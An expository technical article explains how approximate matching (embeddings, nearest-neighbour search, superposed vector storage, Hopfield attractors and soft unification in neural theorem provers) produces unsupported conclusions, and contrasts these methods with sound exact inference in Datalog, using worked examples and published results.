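# Soundness and hallucination in neural reasoning: how approximate matching produces unsupported answers, and how to guard against it

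## What soundness means and what approximate matching changes

A reasoning procedure is sound if every conclusion it draws follows from its facts and rules. Programs that compare symbols exactly can be sound, and for simple logical languages the proof takes a paragraph. Many current AI systems reason in other ways. Some turn words and facts into vectors of numbers and treat two items as the same when their vectors are close. Others fit a function to a very large number of examples and apply it to new cases. These systems can handle paraphrases, misspellings and gaps in their data, which usually defeat an exact program, but they sometimes give a confident answer that nothing in their data supports. In language models, a plausible but false or unsupported statement given as an answer is usually called a hallucination.

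### Exact inference in Datalog

Datalog is a small logic-programming language whose programs consist only of facts and rules. The program below adapts a family example from *Tensor Logic* (Domingos, 2025), which proposes a programming language that combines logic and neural networks.

```
Ancestor(Alice, Bob)
Parent(Bob, Charlie)
Parent(Charlie, Dana)
Ancestor(x, z) ← Ancestor(x, y), Parent(y, z)
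```

The three facts are that Alice is an ancestor of Bob, Bob is a parent of Charlie, and Charlie is a parent of Dana. In the rule, the arrow means "if" and the comma means "and", so x is an ancestor of z if x is an ancestor of some y and y is a parent of z.

Two common ways to run such a program are forward chaining and backward chaining. Forward chaining applies the rule to the facts until it produces no new ones. Ancestor(Alice, Bob) and Parent(Bob, Charlie) give Ancestor(Alice, Charlie). Adding Parent(Charlie, Dana) gives Ancestor(Alice, Dana), and a further pass adds nothing. Backward chaining starts from a question. To check Ancestor(Alice, Dana), the program finds no matching fact, but the left-hand side of the rule matches if x is Alice and z is Dana. The program must then find a y who is a parent of Dana and has Alice as an ancestor. Only Charlie is a parent of Dana, and applying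 the rule again reduces Ancestor(Alice, Charlie) to two stored facts.

The knowledge base, KB, is the set of facts and rules. KB ⊢ g means that a procedure derives g from KB, and KB ⊨ g means that g follows from KB, so g is true in every situation where all the facts and rules are true. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 5.2*, call a procedure sound if everything it derives follows from KB (KB ⊢ g implies KB ⊨ g), and complete if it derives everything that follows from KB (KB ⊨ g implies KB ⊢ g). Neither property is worth much alone, since a program that never answers is sound and a program that derives every possible statement is complete.

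Forward chaining has both. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of the artint.info textbook that goes with those slides, proves soundness by contradiction. Suppose the procedure derives something that does not follow from the knowledge base, and let h be the first such conclusion. Everything required by the rule that produced h was derived earlier, so it does follow. Since h does not follow, there is a situation in which the whole knowledge base is true but h is false. In that situation the rule has true conditions and a false conclusion, so the rule is false. But the rule belongs to the knowledge base, all of which is true, so no such h exists. The textbook proves this for rules without variables, and the proof carries over to Datalog because each rule can be written out once for every combination of names. The proof depends on exact matching, which means that the items the procedure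 found must be the same items that the rule requires.

A proof of Parent(x, Bob), which would identify Bob's parent, fails because no stored fact has Parent as its relation and Bob in second place, and no rule has Parent on its left-hand side. The program therefore returns "no". According to artint.info, this "no" means only that the knowledge base does not settle the question. The program also returns "no" when asked whether Bob is an ancestor of Charlie, even though Bob is Charlie's parent, because it lacks the rule that parents are ancestors. Domingos's version includes this as a second rule.

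### Embeddings and nearest-neighbour search

An embedding is a vector of numbers that stands for an object, a word or a relation. Systems compare embeddings by a similarity score, usually the dot product or the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. A nearest-neighbour search returns the k stored items whose embeddings are most similar to the query's embedding, where the designer picks k in advance.

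Such a search gives a different result for the question about Bob's parent. In this example, every person and relation has a vector of length one, and a fact is represented by the vectors for its relation, first person and second person, joined end to end. The vectors of different people have similarity 0, and those of Parent and Ancestor have similarity 0.9, since training tends to place words with related uses close together. The query has only two filled slots, Parent and Bob. Its cosine with a stored fact is the sum of the similarities in those slots, divided by √2 × √3, or about 2.45. For Ancestor(Alice, Bob), the sum is 0.9 + 1, which gives a cosine of 0.78. For each of the two Parent facts, it is 1 + 0, which gives 0.41. The search therefore returns Ancestor(Alice, Bob), and a system that fills the blank from the nearest fact answers "Alice".

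This is a false match, a match between items that differ in the respect the question asks about. Alice could be Bob's mother or his great-grandmother. If the matched fact is deleted, the search returns one of the Parent facts instead, at 0.41. If someone asks for the boiling point of lead, all three facts may score close to zero, but the search still returns the highest-scoring one because it has no equivalent of a failed proof in Datalog.

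*Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this matters in a realistic collection. The researchers embedded 8.83 million text documents and 250 general-knowledge questions, retrieved the 100 nearest documents for each question, and had a language model judge which were relevant. For 40% of the questions, at most 15 of the 100 documents were relevant, and for three questions none were. The scores were a poor guide to relevance, averaging 0.77 for relevant documents and 0.73 for irrelevant ones. The relevance labels are somewhat uncertain, since a second model agreed with 91.1% of those in a sample. The search compared each question with every document, so the irrelevant results did not come from the shortcuts that large systems use to save time (the "approximate" in "approximate nearest-neighbour search" refers to those shortcuts).

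Designers accept this risk because similarity finds things that exact comparison misses, such as a document that answers a question in different words. Similarity can also extend reasoning because, as Domingos puts it, similar objects "borrow" inferences from each other, with a weight proportional to their similarity. Some theorem provers compare symbols by similarity within the proof itself, a step known as soft unification. Whether the benefits justify the risk depends partly on how similar the stored items are to one another. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), which describes a way to store facts outside a language model, proposes checking how similar the retrieved items are to one another. When they are nearly alike, the system switches to matching exact keys, because embedding similarity may be unable to pick the right item.

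### Truth, support, calibration and accuracy

People who say that a system "gets things right" can easily confuse four properties: truth, support, accuracy and calibration. A single answer is true if it agrees with the world, and supported if it follows from what the system holds, whether as stored facts or as learned knowledge. Across many answers, accuracy is the share that are right, and calibration is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence.

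Suppose that Alice really is Bob's mother. The answer "Alice" is then true only by luck, because the system would have given the same answer if she were his grandmother. Now suppose that a clerk entered Parent(Bob, Charlie) by mistake and the two are unrelated. Datalog will derive that Alice is an ancestor of Charlie, which is supported but probably false. Poole and Mackworth say that the results of a sound procedure are correct, by which they mean correct relative to the knowledge base.

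A system can also be highly accurate without support for its answers. If a program always answers "no" when asked whether one of two people picked at random from a city's population register is an ancestor of the other, it will nearly always be right without consulting any records. A sound program, meanwhile, may have low accuracy because it can answer few questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) separates accuracy over all questions from "attempted accuracy", which counts only the questions a system answers. A prover with true but sparse facts might answer 40 out of 100 questions, all correctly, for an accuracy of 40% and an attempted accuracy of 100%.

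A perfectly calibrated system can still make many errors. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right, it is perfectly calibrated. Its confidence accurately reflects the error rate but doesn't help a user find the ten wrong answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* describes a more extreme case, in which a system assigns 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This system is also perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, an ability known as discrimination. A system can also be accurate without being calibrated, for example if it is right 95 times out of 100 but always reports 60% confidence.

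Language models are often poor at both calibration and discrimination. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were generally overconfident in their own answers, with no clear difference in confidence between correct and incorrect ones. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the model. Such figures depend on how confidence is measured, since a model can word the same answer in many ways. Researchers usually handle this by grouping answers with the same meaning or splitting a long response into separate claims, according to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026). They then estimate confidence by asking the model for a number, training a separate estimator or sampling repeatedly.

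### Closed and open worlds

If nobody knows who Bob's parents are, whether "Alice" was an error depends on what a missing fact means. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) sets out two conventions. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that the database neither proves nor refutes is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, a basic fact that the database does not prove is taken to be false.

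The closed-world assumption suits an airline's timetable. If no entry shows Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, a traveller can conclude that it does not. Reiter's other example is a school with four teachers, a to d, and three students, A to C. The records show that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Under the open-world assumption, a query for the teachers who do not teach B returns no names, because the database contains no negative facts. Under the closed-world assumption, it returns c and d, as most people would expect. Listing every negative fact would avoid the problem, but negative facts generally far outnumber positive ones.

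As Reiter stressed, the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. In the family program, it makes Parent(Alice, Bob) false, so "Alice" is plainly an error. But it also makes it false that Bob is an ancestor of Charlie, which shows that total knowledge has to cover the rules as well as the facts. Adding a fact can invalidate closed-world conclusions, as artint.info's *Complete Knowledge Assumption* notes, whereas adding to a plain Datalog program never removes an earlier conclusion. The assumption can also produce a contradiction. If a database holds only the statement "P(a) or P(b)", neither P(a) nor P(b) can be proved, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the statement. Reiter showed that this never happens in consistent Horn databases, which include Datalog programs.

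We can rarely assume that a collection of general knowledge about people, places and events is complete. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), a survey, therefore starts from the open-world assumption and argues for storing important negative facts explicitly. The text that language models learn from has the same kind of gaps, which is one reason researchers disagree about which model answers to call hallucinations.

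### Definitions of hallucination

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then used it for content that the source document does not support, even if that content is true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, the term came to cover factual errors in general. Three definitions are now in common use.

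One kind of hallucination, which researchers call "intrinsic", contradicts the prompt. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the prompt gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998. This counts as a hallucination even though 1998 is factually correct.

Hallucination can also mean output that contradicts facts about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible falsehoods, which they attribute to the statistics of training and to tests that reward guessing. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

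The remaining definition compares an answer with the data the model was given. The benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) counts an answer as a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input, and treats factual correctness separately. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 may say that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is wrong after the Paris games of 2024, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. A description of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, does count as one.

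An answer can count as a hallucination under one of these definitions but not another. The 1998 answer fails only the test against the prompt, the Tokyo answer only the test against the world, and a lucky "Alice" only the test against the data. "Extrinsic" hallucination originally meant a statement that can't be verified from the source, but Bang and colleagues use it for inconsistency with the training data, and Kalai and colleagues for contradiction of either the training data or external reality. The choice of definition matters in practice because a model that declines to answer when unsure hallucinates less under the data-based definition, even though it knows no more facts. The data-based definition is also hard to apply, since outsiders seldom know exactly what a model's training data contains. Bang and colleagues work around this by assuming that most advanced models have trained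 on Wikipedia, and by asking about invented things.

Some researchers see hallucination as mainly a problem of calibration, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* extends this view to several other failures of language models. Liu and colleagues object that calibration can suppress a false statement without correcting the mistake behind it. For example, a well-calibrated agent that operates a web page but has no representation of its "Submit" button may express uncertainty about how to proceed, but it will still fail at the task.

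They propose that anyone who speaks of hallucination should first specify a reference world (what counts as true), which parts of it the model can access, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer is true, false or unknown, and the answer counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Suppose a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the passage is the reference world, but not if the real world is.

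Claims that come out as "unknown" do not count as hallucinations in this sense, so the classification can depend on whether the reference world is open or closed. If the family program is an open world, "Alice" is an unsupported conclusion but not a hallucination. It becomes one if the designer declares the list of parents complete. Liu and colleagues make such a declaration in their web-page example, where they stipulate that the page contains exactly the elements in its code, so a button missing from the code does not exist.

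## Facts stored in shared vectors and the false memories they create

A computer can apply Datalog's rules by doing arithmetic on tables of numbers. The results stay sound as long as every possible fact has its own cell. To save space, a designer can let many facts share the same numbers, but the facts then interfere with one another, so a fact that nobody stored can look like a stored one.

### Rules as arithmetic on tables

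Domingos represents each relation as a table of zeros and ones, which he calls a Boolean tensor. In the table P for Parent, the cell in Bob's row and Charlie's column holds 1, and the cells of unrecorded pairs hold 0. With A as the table for Ancestor, the rule from the family program becomes:

```
A(x, z) = H( Σy A(x, y) × P(y, z) )
```

Each product is 1 only if x is an ancestor of y and y is a parent of z. The sum runs over every possible y, and the step function H turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 unchanged. Bob is the only y that contributes for Alice and Charlie, so A(Alice, Charlie) becomes 1. A second pass sets A(Alice, Dana) to 1. Without the step function, each cell would hold the number of lines of descent, so the cell for a woman who is someone's great-grandmother through two lines would be 2.

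Shah and Zadrozny (2026), in *Implementing Tensor Logic*, ran this calculation on a biblical genealogy of 1,972 people and 1,727 parent links. They began with a copy of the parent table and kept adding the rule's output until a pass produced nothing new. The first pass found 1,414 new pairs. The calculation converged in 74 passes, with 33,945 ancestor pairs in the table. The number of passes is in line with the 76 or so generations from Adam to Jesus in Luke's Gospel.

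Shah and Zadrozny checked that the finished table contained every parent link, that another pass added nothing, and that nobody was their own ancestor. All three checks succeeded, but they are better at catching missing pairs than false ones. A table that made everyone an ancestor of everyone born later would also pass. A better reason to trust the 33,945 pairs is that the calculation can change a cell from 0 to 1 only if some y meets both conditions of the rule.

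The full table has about 3.9 million cells, of which fewer than 1% hold a 1. A table for a million people would have a trillion cells. Databases avoid storing all these cells by listing only those that hold a 1. Domingos is more interested in compressing the tables into smaller, denser ones that suit graphics processors. He says this compression introduces a small probability of error.

### A set stored as a sum of vectors

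The error is easiest to calculate for a set. Suppose that every object has a random vector of length one in D dimensions, and that a system stores a set of N objects by adding up their vectors. To test whether an object belongs to the set, the system takes the dot product of the object's vector with the sum:

```
score(a) = (e1 + e2 + ... + eN) · a = e1·a + e2·a + ... + eN·a
```

If the object is a member, one of these terms is the dot product of a unit vector with itself, which is exactly 1. Each of the other terms is the dot product of two unrelated random vectors. If we rotate the axes so that a points along the first one, this dot product is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's D coordinates add up to 1 and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/D. A typical term therefore has a size of about 1/√D. Terms are as often negative as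 positive, so they partly cancel, and their sum has a standard deviation of about √(N/D). Members score about 1 and non-members about 0, with noise of this size in both cases, and Domingos sets the threshold halfway between, at 1/2.

With 100 members and 2,500 dimensions, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A non-member passes the test only if its noise exceeds 2.5 standard deviations, which happens about 0.62% of the time. If the system tests a million objects to list the members, about 6,200 non-members will pass along with about 99 of the 100 real members, so more than 98% of the objects on the list will be non-members. With 10,000 dimensions, the threshold is five standard deviations away, and the expected number of false members falls to 0.3.

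The designer draws the vectors at random once, and they stay fixed after that. The same false members therefore pass every time, so repeating the question doesn't expose them.

*Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) gives bounds on how many dimensions are enough for reliable answers. (Vector symbolic architectures represent symbols as long random vectors and combine them by arithmetic.) For M questions about a set of N items, a number of dimensions proportional to N log(M/δ) is enough to answer all of them correctly with probability at least 1 − δ. Storing twice as many items therefore takes about twice as many dimensions, but asking more questions raises the number only slightly. In the example above, going from a million candidates to a billion would raise the requirement from 10,000 dimensions to about 15,400, for the same 0.3 false members.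 *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) reports that its experiments agreed closely with earlier formulas for capacity.

Domingos compares the vector sum to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records each item by marking a few positions in a shared row of bits. The filter reports an item as stored if all of that item's positions are marked. Other items can together have marked the same positions, so the filter, like the vector sum, can report an item that was never stored. However, it never misses a stored item, whereas the vector sum can.

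### Relations stored as sums of products

To store Parent(Bob, Charlie), a system has to record who is the parent and who is the child. It can do this with a tensor product, which turns two vectors of length D into a D × D table. The cell in row i and column j holds the i-th number of Bob's vector times the j-th number of Charlie's. The system adds up the tables of all the facts to get a single table for the whole relation. To test whether x is a parent of y, it multiplies this table cell by cell with the tensor product of x and y and adds up the results to get a score. Each stored fact Parent(a, b) contributes (a·x) × (b·y) to that score.

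If the stored fact is the one in question, it contributes 1 × 1. A fact with only one of the two names in the right place contributes 1 times a random dot product, or about 1/√D. A fact with neither name in the right place contributes the product of two random dot products, or about 1/D.

As a result, the most likely false facts are those that closely resemble real ones. Suppose a table with 100 dimensions holds Parent(Bob, Charlie) and Parent(Charlie, Dana). Each shares a name in the same position with the query Parent(Bob, Dana), so each adds noise of about 0.1, and together they add about 0.14. Neither shares a name in the same position with Parent(Dana, Alice), so the total noise for that query is about 0.014. If the system makes a mistake, it is much more likely to return Parent(Bob, Dana), which makes Bob the parent of his grandchild, than Parent(Dana, Alice).

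The effect is far stronger for people who appear in many facts. Suppose someone stored the genealogy's 33,945 ancestor pairs in a table with 1,000 dimensions, which would take about a quarter as many cells as the exact table. Adam has 821 descendants. When the system checks whether Adam is an ancestor of someone who is not among them, those 821 facts add noise with a standard deviation of 0.91, and the other 33,000 or so facts raise the total only to 0.92. The threshold of 1/2 is about half a standard deviation away, so the system would wrongly count around 340 of Adam's 1,150 non-descendants as his descendants. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.18 when the system checks whether a person with no recorded children is an ancestor of a person with no recorded parents. Spot checks on random pairs would therefore understate how often the system is wrong about Adam.

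Relations can have vectors too, so one three-way table can hold an entire database. If the vectors are random, a stored fact that differs from the query in only one of the three slots adds noise of about 1/√D. But learned embeddings are not random. If Parent and Ancestor have a similarity of 0.9, as in the nearest-neighbour example, the stored fact Ancestor(Alice, Bob) adds 0.9 to the score of Parent(Alice, Bob). That is well above the threshold, and adding dimensions won't help if the similarity stays the same.

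Interference disappears if the vectors are orthonormal, that is, of length one and at right angles to one another. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (Smolensky, Lee and colleagues, 2016) makes this assumption to answer questions about short stories. In one story, John picks up an apple and walks to the office and then to the kitchen. From "the apple is at John" and "John is at the kitchen", the system infers that the apple is at the kitchen. It multiplies the table of facts by itself and sums over the slot where the two facts must agree. If the names in that slot differ, their dot product is exactly 0, so no false facts arise.

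Smolensky and colleagues note that the vectors need only be linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) if the system reads the table with a matching set of "unbinding" vectors. A space of D dimensions can contain at most D linearly independent vectors, so storing a million names exactly takes a million dimensions. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe Domingos's tensor logic as exact when the embeddings are orthonormal and the set of objects is fixed in advance.

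### Clean-up between steps

Interference grows when a system chains inferences. Applying the ancestor rule to vector sums in effect combines every stored ancestor fact with every stored parent fact. Ancestor(a, b) and Parent(c, d) produce Ancestor(a, d) with a weight of b·c. This weight is 1 if b and c are the same person, but if they are different people it is typically about 1/√D instead of 0. The first pass over the biblical genealogy involves nearly three million such combinations, while the exact calculation found only 1,414 new pairs. Almost all the rest would remain in the result as faint false facts, and the next pass would combine them with the parent facts again.

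Domingos's remedy is to extract the facts at regular intervals and embed them again. The system scores every candidate fact, applies a threshold to set each score to 1 or 0, and builds a new sum from the facts that passed. At the extreme, it does this after each application of a rule. Researchers who study vector symbolic architectures call a similar operation clean-up, and Clarkson and colleagues point out that it amounts to many membership tests in parallel. Clean-up removes the faint facts before they can accumulate, but it requires a complete list of candidates and a lot of computation. For the genealogy, the system would have to score 3.9 million pairs after every pass, so much of the saving from compact storage would be in memory rather than computation.

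The system can't avoid this work by rounding the stored numbers directly. Clarkson and colleagues analyse a scheme that adds vectors of +1s and −1s and rounds every coordinate back to +1 or −1 after each addition. Once the sum contains r items, a given coordinate matches the first item's with probability 1/2 + 1/2^r. With ten items that is 50.1%, barely better than chance.

Clean-up can also make an error permanent. If noise pushes a false fact past the threshold, the system stores it again at full weight, and nothing distinguishes it from a real fact. At 0.3 false facts per step, 74 steps would add about 22 of them if each step produced a new set of facts. Each false fact can lead to others. In the genealogy, Abram has 698 descendants, so if a single false pair made someone Abram's ancestor, later passes would apply the rule correctly to that false premise and make the same person an ancestor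 of all 698 as well.

### Hopfield networks and spurious states

A Hopfield network, proposed by John Hopfield in 1982, can restore a damaged memory without searching a list of candidates. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) describes a network of n neurons, each with a value of +1 or −1, in which a memory is a pattern of these values. The connection between two neurons is the product of their values, summed over all the stored patterns and divided by n, so it is positive if the two neurons usually have the same value in those patterns. To recall a memory, the network starts from a damaged version of it. It then picks neurons at random, one at a time, and sets each to the sign of the sum of the other neurons' values, weighted by their connections to it.

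These updates never raise a quantity called the energy:

```
E = −½ Σij xi Jij xj
```

Here x is the current state and J holds the connections. Since the network has a finite number of states, it eventually reaches one that no update changes. Such a state is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it form its basin of attraction. If the network holds few enough patterns, each pattern is an attractor, and a moderately damaged copy leads back to the original.

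The stored patterns interfere much as the members of a set do. Each pattern influences an update in proportion to its overlap with the current state. The overlap is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones. When the network is in one of its P stored patterns, that pattern contributes a signal of 1 in the right direction at every neuron, and the other patterns add noise of about √(P/n), the same formula as for sets, except that n is the number of neurons instead of dimensions.

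For random patterns, the storage limit is about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or about 140 patterns in a network of 1,000 neurons. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports that a network pushed past this limit loses all its patterns at once rather than one by one. Even at the limit, recall is slightly inexact. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) reviews earlier work that puts the limit for error-free recall much lower, at n/(4 ln n) patterns for n neurons, or about 36 patterns for 1,000 neurons.

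Networks below capacity can also have attractors that were never stored, called spurious states. Yampolskaya and Mehta say the most common are mixtures of an odd number of patterns. In a mixture of three random patterns, for example, each neuron has the value it takes in at least two of them. The mixture agrees with each pattern at about three quarters of the neurons, which is an overlap of 0.5. Because the overlaps are equal, the three patterns influence the next update equally and every neuron keeps its majority value, so the mixture is stable. Mixtures of an even number of patterns are unstable because they can produce ties.

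A spurious state can sometimes be recognised by its energy, which is −n/2 times the sum of the squared overlaps. This is −0.5n for a stored pattern and −0.375n for a mixture of three, but the test becomes less reliable as the network stores more patterns. McAlister and colleagues report that above about 0.05 patterns per neuron, the states with the lowest energy may be spurious ones that resemble none of the stored patterns. The network also settles into some state from any starting point, so, like nearest-neighbour search, it cannot indicate that nothing matches.

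Newer designs, called dense associative memories, reduce the interference by giving much more weight to the patterns with the highest overlap. According to Pham, their capacity can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. One version has nearly the same update rule as attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different parts of a text. This version can still settle on an average of several similar patterns if its temperature is too high.

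### New attractors that resemble valid examples

The capacity limit of 0.14 applies to random patterns, but most real data have structure. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) describes a network whose patterns were built from a smaller set of hidden features. Besides the usual regime, in which the network recalls the patterns, it had another in which it could recover the features, even though only the patterns had been stored.

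In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples*, Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues (2024) ran one set of simulations with 32,000 neurons. They formed each example by combining a few features and taking the sign of the result at every neuron. With few examples, the network recalled them all. As they added more, recall failed and then the features became attractors. With more still, the stored examples became stable again, and so did combinations of the same features that the network had never stored.

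Kalaj and colleagues attribute this to spurious states. Once the features are attractors, mixtures of them are attractors too, for the same reason as the majority patterns above. Every valid example in this experiment is by construction a mixture of features, so the states that count as errors in an ordinary Hopfield network are correct here.

D'Amico, Bocchi and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-likelihood produces associative memories able to generalize, even for asymmetric couplings*, found a similar change in networks that learn their connections. They trained each neuron to predict its own value from the values of the others. One dataset consisted of black-and-white images of handwritten digits, each with 196 pixels. A network trained on few images left those images unchanged. When it was trained on many, both the training images and unseen ones settled into states that had an overlap of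 about 0.85 with the starting image, so roughly 15 pixels changed. They judged by eye that the resulting digits were good.

D'Amico and colleagues got weaker results for proteins. After training on many sequences from a protein family, the network preserved only about 55% to 60% of the positions in a natural sequence, whether or not it had trained on that sequence. The attractors were related to real proteins but did not reproduce them, and the researchers could not judge the quality of these attractors by eye as they had with the digits.

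Researchers now often regard such states as useful. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) describes them as meaningful generalizations of the training data. Whether that is right depends partly on what the network is used for. A new attractor may be a good answer when someone asks the digit network for a plausible 7, but the same attractor is a false memory when they ask whether a particular scan was in the archive. Its stability doesn't show whether the scan was stored, because stored and unseen images end up equally close to attractors.

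Pham also found spurious states in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Pham classed a generated image as memorized if it nearly matched a training image, spurious if it nearly matched only other generated images, and generalized if it matched neither. In four image collections, memorized images became rarer and generalized ones more common as the training set grew. Spurious images were most common around the transition between the two. In a simpler test with training points on a circle, a model trained on nine points had distinct attractors absent from its data, while the low-energy states of a model trained on 1,000 points formed a continuous ring. Pham cautions that these results do not prove that spurious states cause generalization.

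Similar records can also merge. McAlister and colleagues trained Hopfield networks on many noisy variants of the same pattern, and the networks formed a "prototype", a stable state that represented the whole group. The prototype's basin of attraction grew with the number of variants and their similarity, but the variants themselves could be lost. This saves capacity, but if the variants were records of different people, the network could retrieve the group's typical record when given a damaged copy of one person's record.

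## Proofs that accept similar symbols as equal

A system that stores every fact separately, so that none interferes with another, can still reach false conclusions if it treats similar symbols as equal while it reasons. In a logic program, unification checks whether a goal matches a fact or the left-hand side of a rule. It can fill in variables, but it fails if two names or two relations differ. Soft unification instead gives the differing symbols a similarity score and continues the proof.

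### What exact provers miss

If a knowledge base contains grandpaOf(Abe, Bart), an exact prover can't use it to answer grandfatherOf(Abe, Bart) unless a rule connects the two relations. Rocktäschel and Riedel (2017), in *End-to-End Differentiable Proving*, object that exact provers can't learn such similarities from data. Ordinary text makes the problem worse because it can express one relation in many ways, such as "is located in" and "lies in". One remedy is to translate every sentence into a logical formula first, but Weber, Minervini and colleagues (2019), in *NLProlog*, call this brittle and error-prone.

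Neural networks handle paraphrases well but have other weaknesses. Rocktäschel and Riedel point out that link predictors, which estimate from embeddings whether a single fact is true, have trouble combining several facts. Weber and colleagues add that question-answering networks tend to need more training data and that their reasoning is hard to inspect.

Soft unification is meant to combine the benefits of both. A rule written for grandfatherOf also works for grandpaOf, and a user can read the finished proof. Since a small change to an embedding makes a small change to the score, the prover can also learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the embeddings to reduce the error.

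### The Neural Theorem Prover

Rocktäschel and Riedel's Neural Theorem Prover follows the backward chaining of Prolog, a logic programming language that contains Datalog. Suppose it has two facts and a rule:

```
LocatedIn(EiffelTower, Paris)
LocatedIn(Brussels, Belgium)
LocatedIn(x, z) ← LocatedIn(x, y), LocatedIn(y, z)
```

The prover starts with a goal and a score of 1. It compares the goal, slot by slot, with every fact and with the left-hand side of every rule. A variable takes on whatever stands in the other slot, at no cost. For two names or two relations, the prover computes a similarity from the distance between their embeddings:

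```
similarity(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖)
```

The similarity is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The proof's new score is the minimum of its old score and all the similarities in the comparison. If the goal matched a fact, that part of the proof is finished. If it matched a rule, the rule's conditions become the next goals and start with the new score. When the prover has tried every combination, it takes the proof with the highest score.

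Suppose Paris and Brussels have a similarity of 0.8, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.22, and all other pairs are less similar. If someone asks whether the Eiffel Tower is in Brussels, the goal matches the first fact exactly except for the city, so the answer scores 0.8. If someone asks whether the tower is in Belgium, the prover applies the rule. The first condition matches the first fact and sets y to Paris. The second condition becomes LocatedIn(Paris, Belgium), which matches LocatedIn(Brussels, Belgium) at 0.8. Both facts are true and the rule is valid, but a single false match leads the prover to place the Eiffel Tower in Belgium.

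A branch of the search fails only if the two statements have different numbers of slots, the prover would have to use the same rule twice, or the proof becomes too deep, so different names never stop it. As a result, almost any question gets some positive score, and the number of candidate proofs grows very quickly. Rocktäschel and Riedel calculate that with 1,000 facts, a rule with two conditions can produce a million proof scores. To save time, they keep only the best matches for the first condition.

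They tested the prover on four knowledge bases by removing facts and asking it to predict them. One covered 244 countries, and the prover had to assign 20 of them to the correct one of five world regions. The easiest version kept each test country's subregion, the next kept only facts about its neighbours, and the hardest also removed many of those neighbours' regions. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the prover scored 90.8, 87.4 and 56.7 on the three versions, while ComplEx, a leading link predictor at the time, scored 99.4, 88.0 and 48.4. The prover did about as well as ComplEx on a collection of facts about nations, slightly worse on a medical vocabulary and much worse on kinship data. A version trained jointly with ComplEx outperformed ComplEx alone on three of the four knowledge bases.

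These were good results in 2017, but they measure how well a system ranks true facts above false ones. Every test country had a correct region among the five, so the prover was never tested on a question without a right answer. The results don't show whether a score of 0.8 is high enough to justify believing an answer.

### Minimum, product and best proof

When a proof's score is the minimum similarity among its matches, the number of weak matches doesn't affect it. For example, a genealogist's program might trace a line of descent through six parish records. If, at each of the five joins, it treats the child in one record as the parent in the next, although they are different people with a similarity of 0.8, the minimum gives the proof a score of 0.8, the same as for one doubtful join. Multiplying the similarities gives 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With ten such joins, the minimum is still 0.8,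 but the product is about 0.11.

The product also penalises good matches. A correct proof that depends on five paraphrases, each with a similarity of 0.95, scores 0.77. The proof that places the Eiffel Tower in Brussels scores higher, because its only imperfect match gives it 0.8 under both methods.

Taking the best proof helps when the right fact is available. If someone asks which city the tower is in, Paris scores 1 and beats Brussels. But if the Paris fact is missing, the prover returns the best remaining answer. The risk grows with the size of the knowledge base, because a new fact can raise the best score but never lower it. If each unrelated fact had an independent 1% chance of scoring above 0.8 against a false query, at least one of 100 such facts would do so about 63% of the time.

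### How training brings siblings together

The prover learns its embeddings by hiding a known fact, finding the best proof of it from the remaining facts, and changing the embeddings to raise that proof's score. If the hidden fact is LocatedIn(Paris, Europe), the best proof may be a match with LocatedIn(Brussels, Europe). Only the cities differ, so training moves their embeddings closer together. Every other fact the cities share, such as being a capital or belonging to the European Union, can have the same effect.

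This is useful for synonyms, which share nearly all their facts. Rocktäschel and Riedel also see a benefit for similar individuals. Their example is Lisa and Maggie, the sisters in *The Simpsons*, who probably live in the same city and have the same parents. But Lisa plays the saxophone, and Maggie, who is a baby, does not. A prover that has learned their similarity from the many facts they share will also use it to infer that Maggie plays the saxophone.

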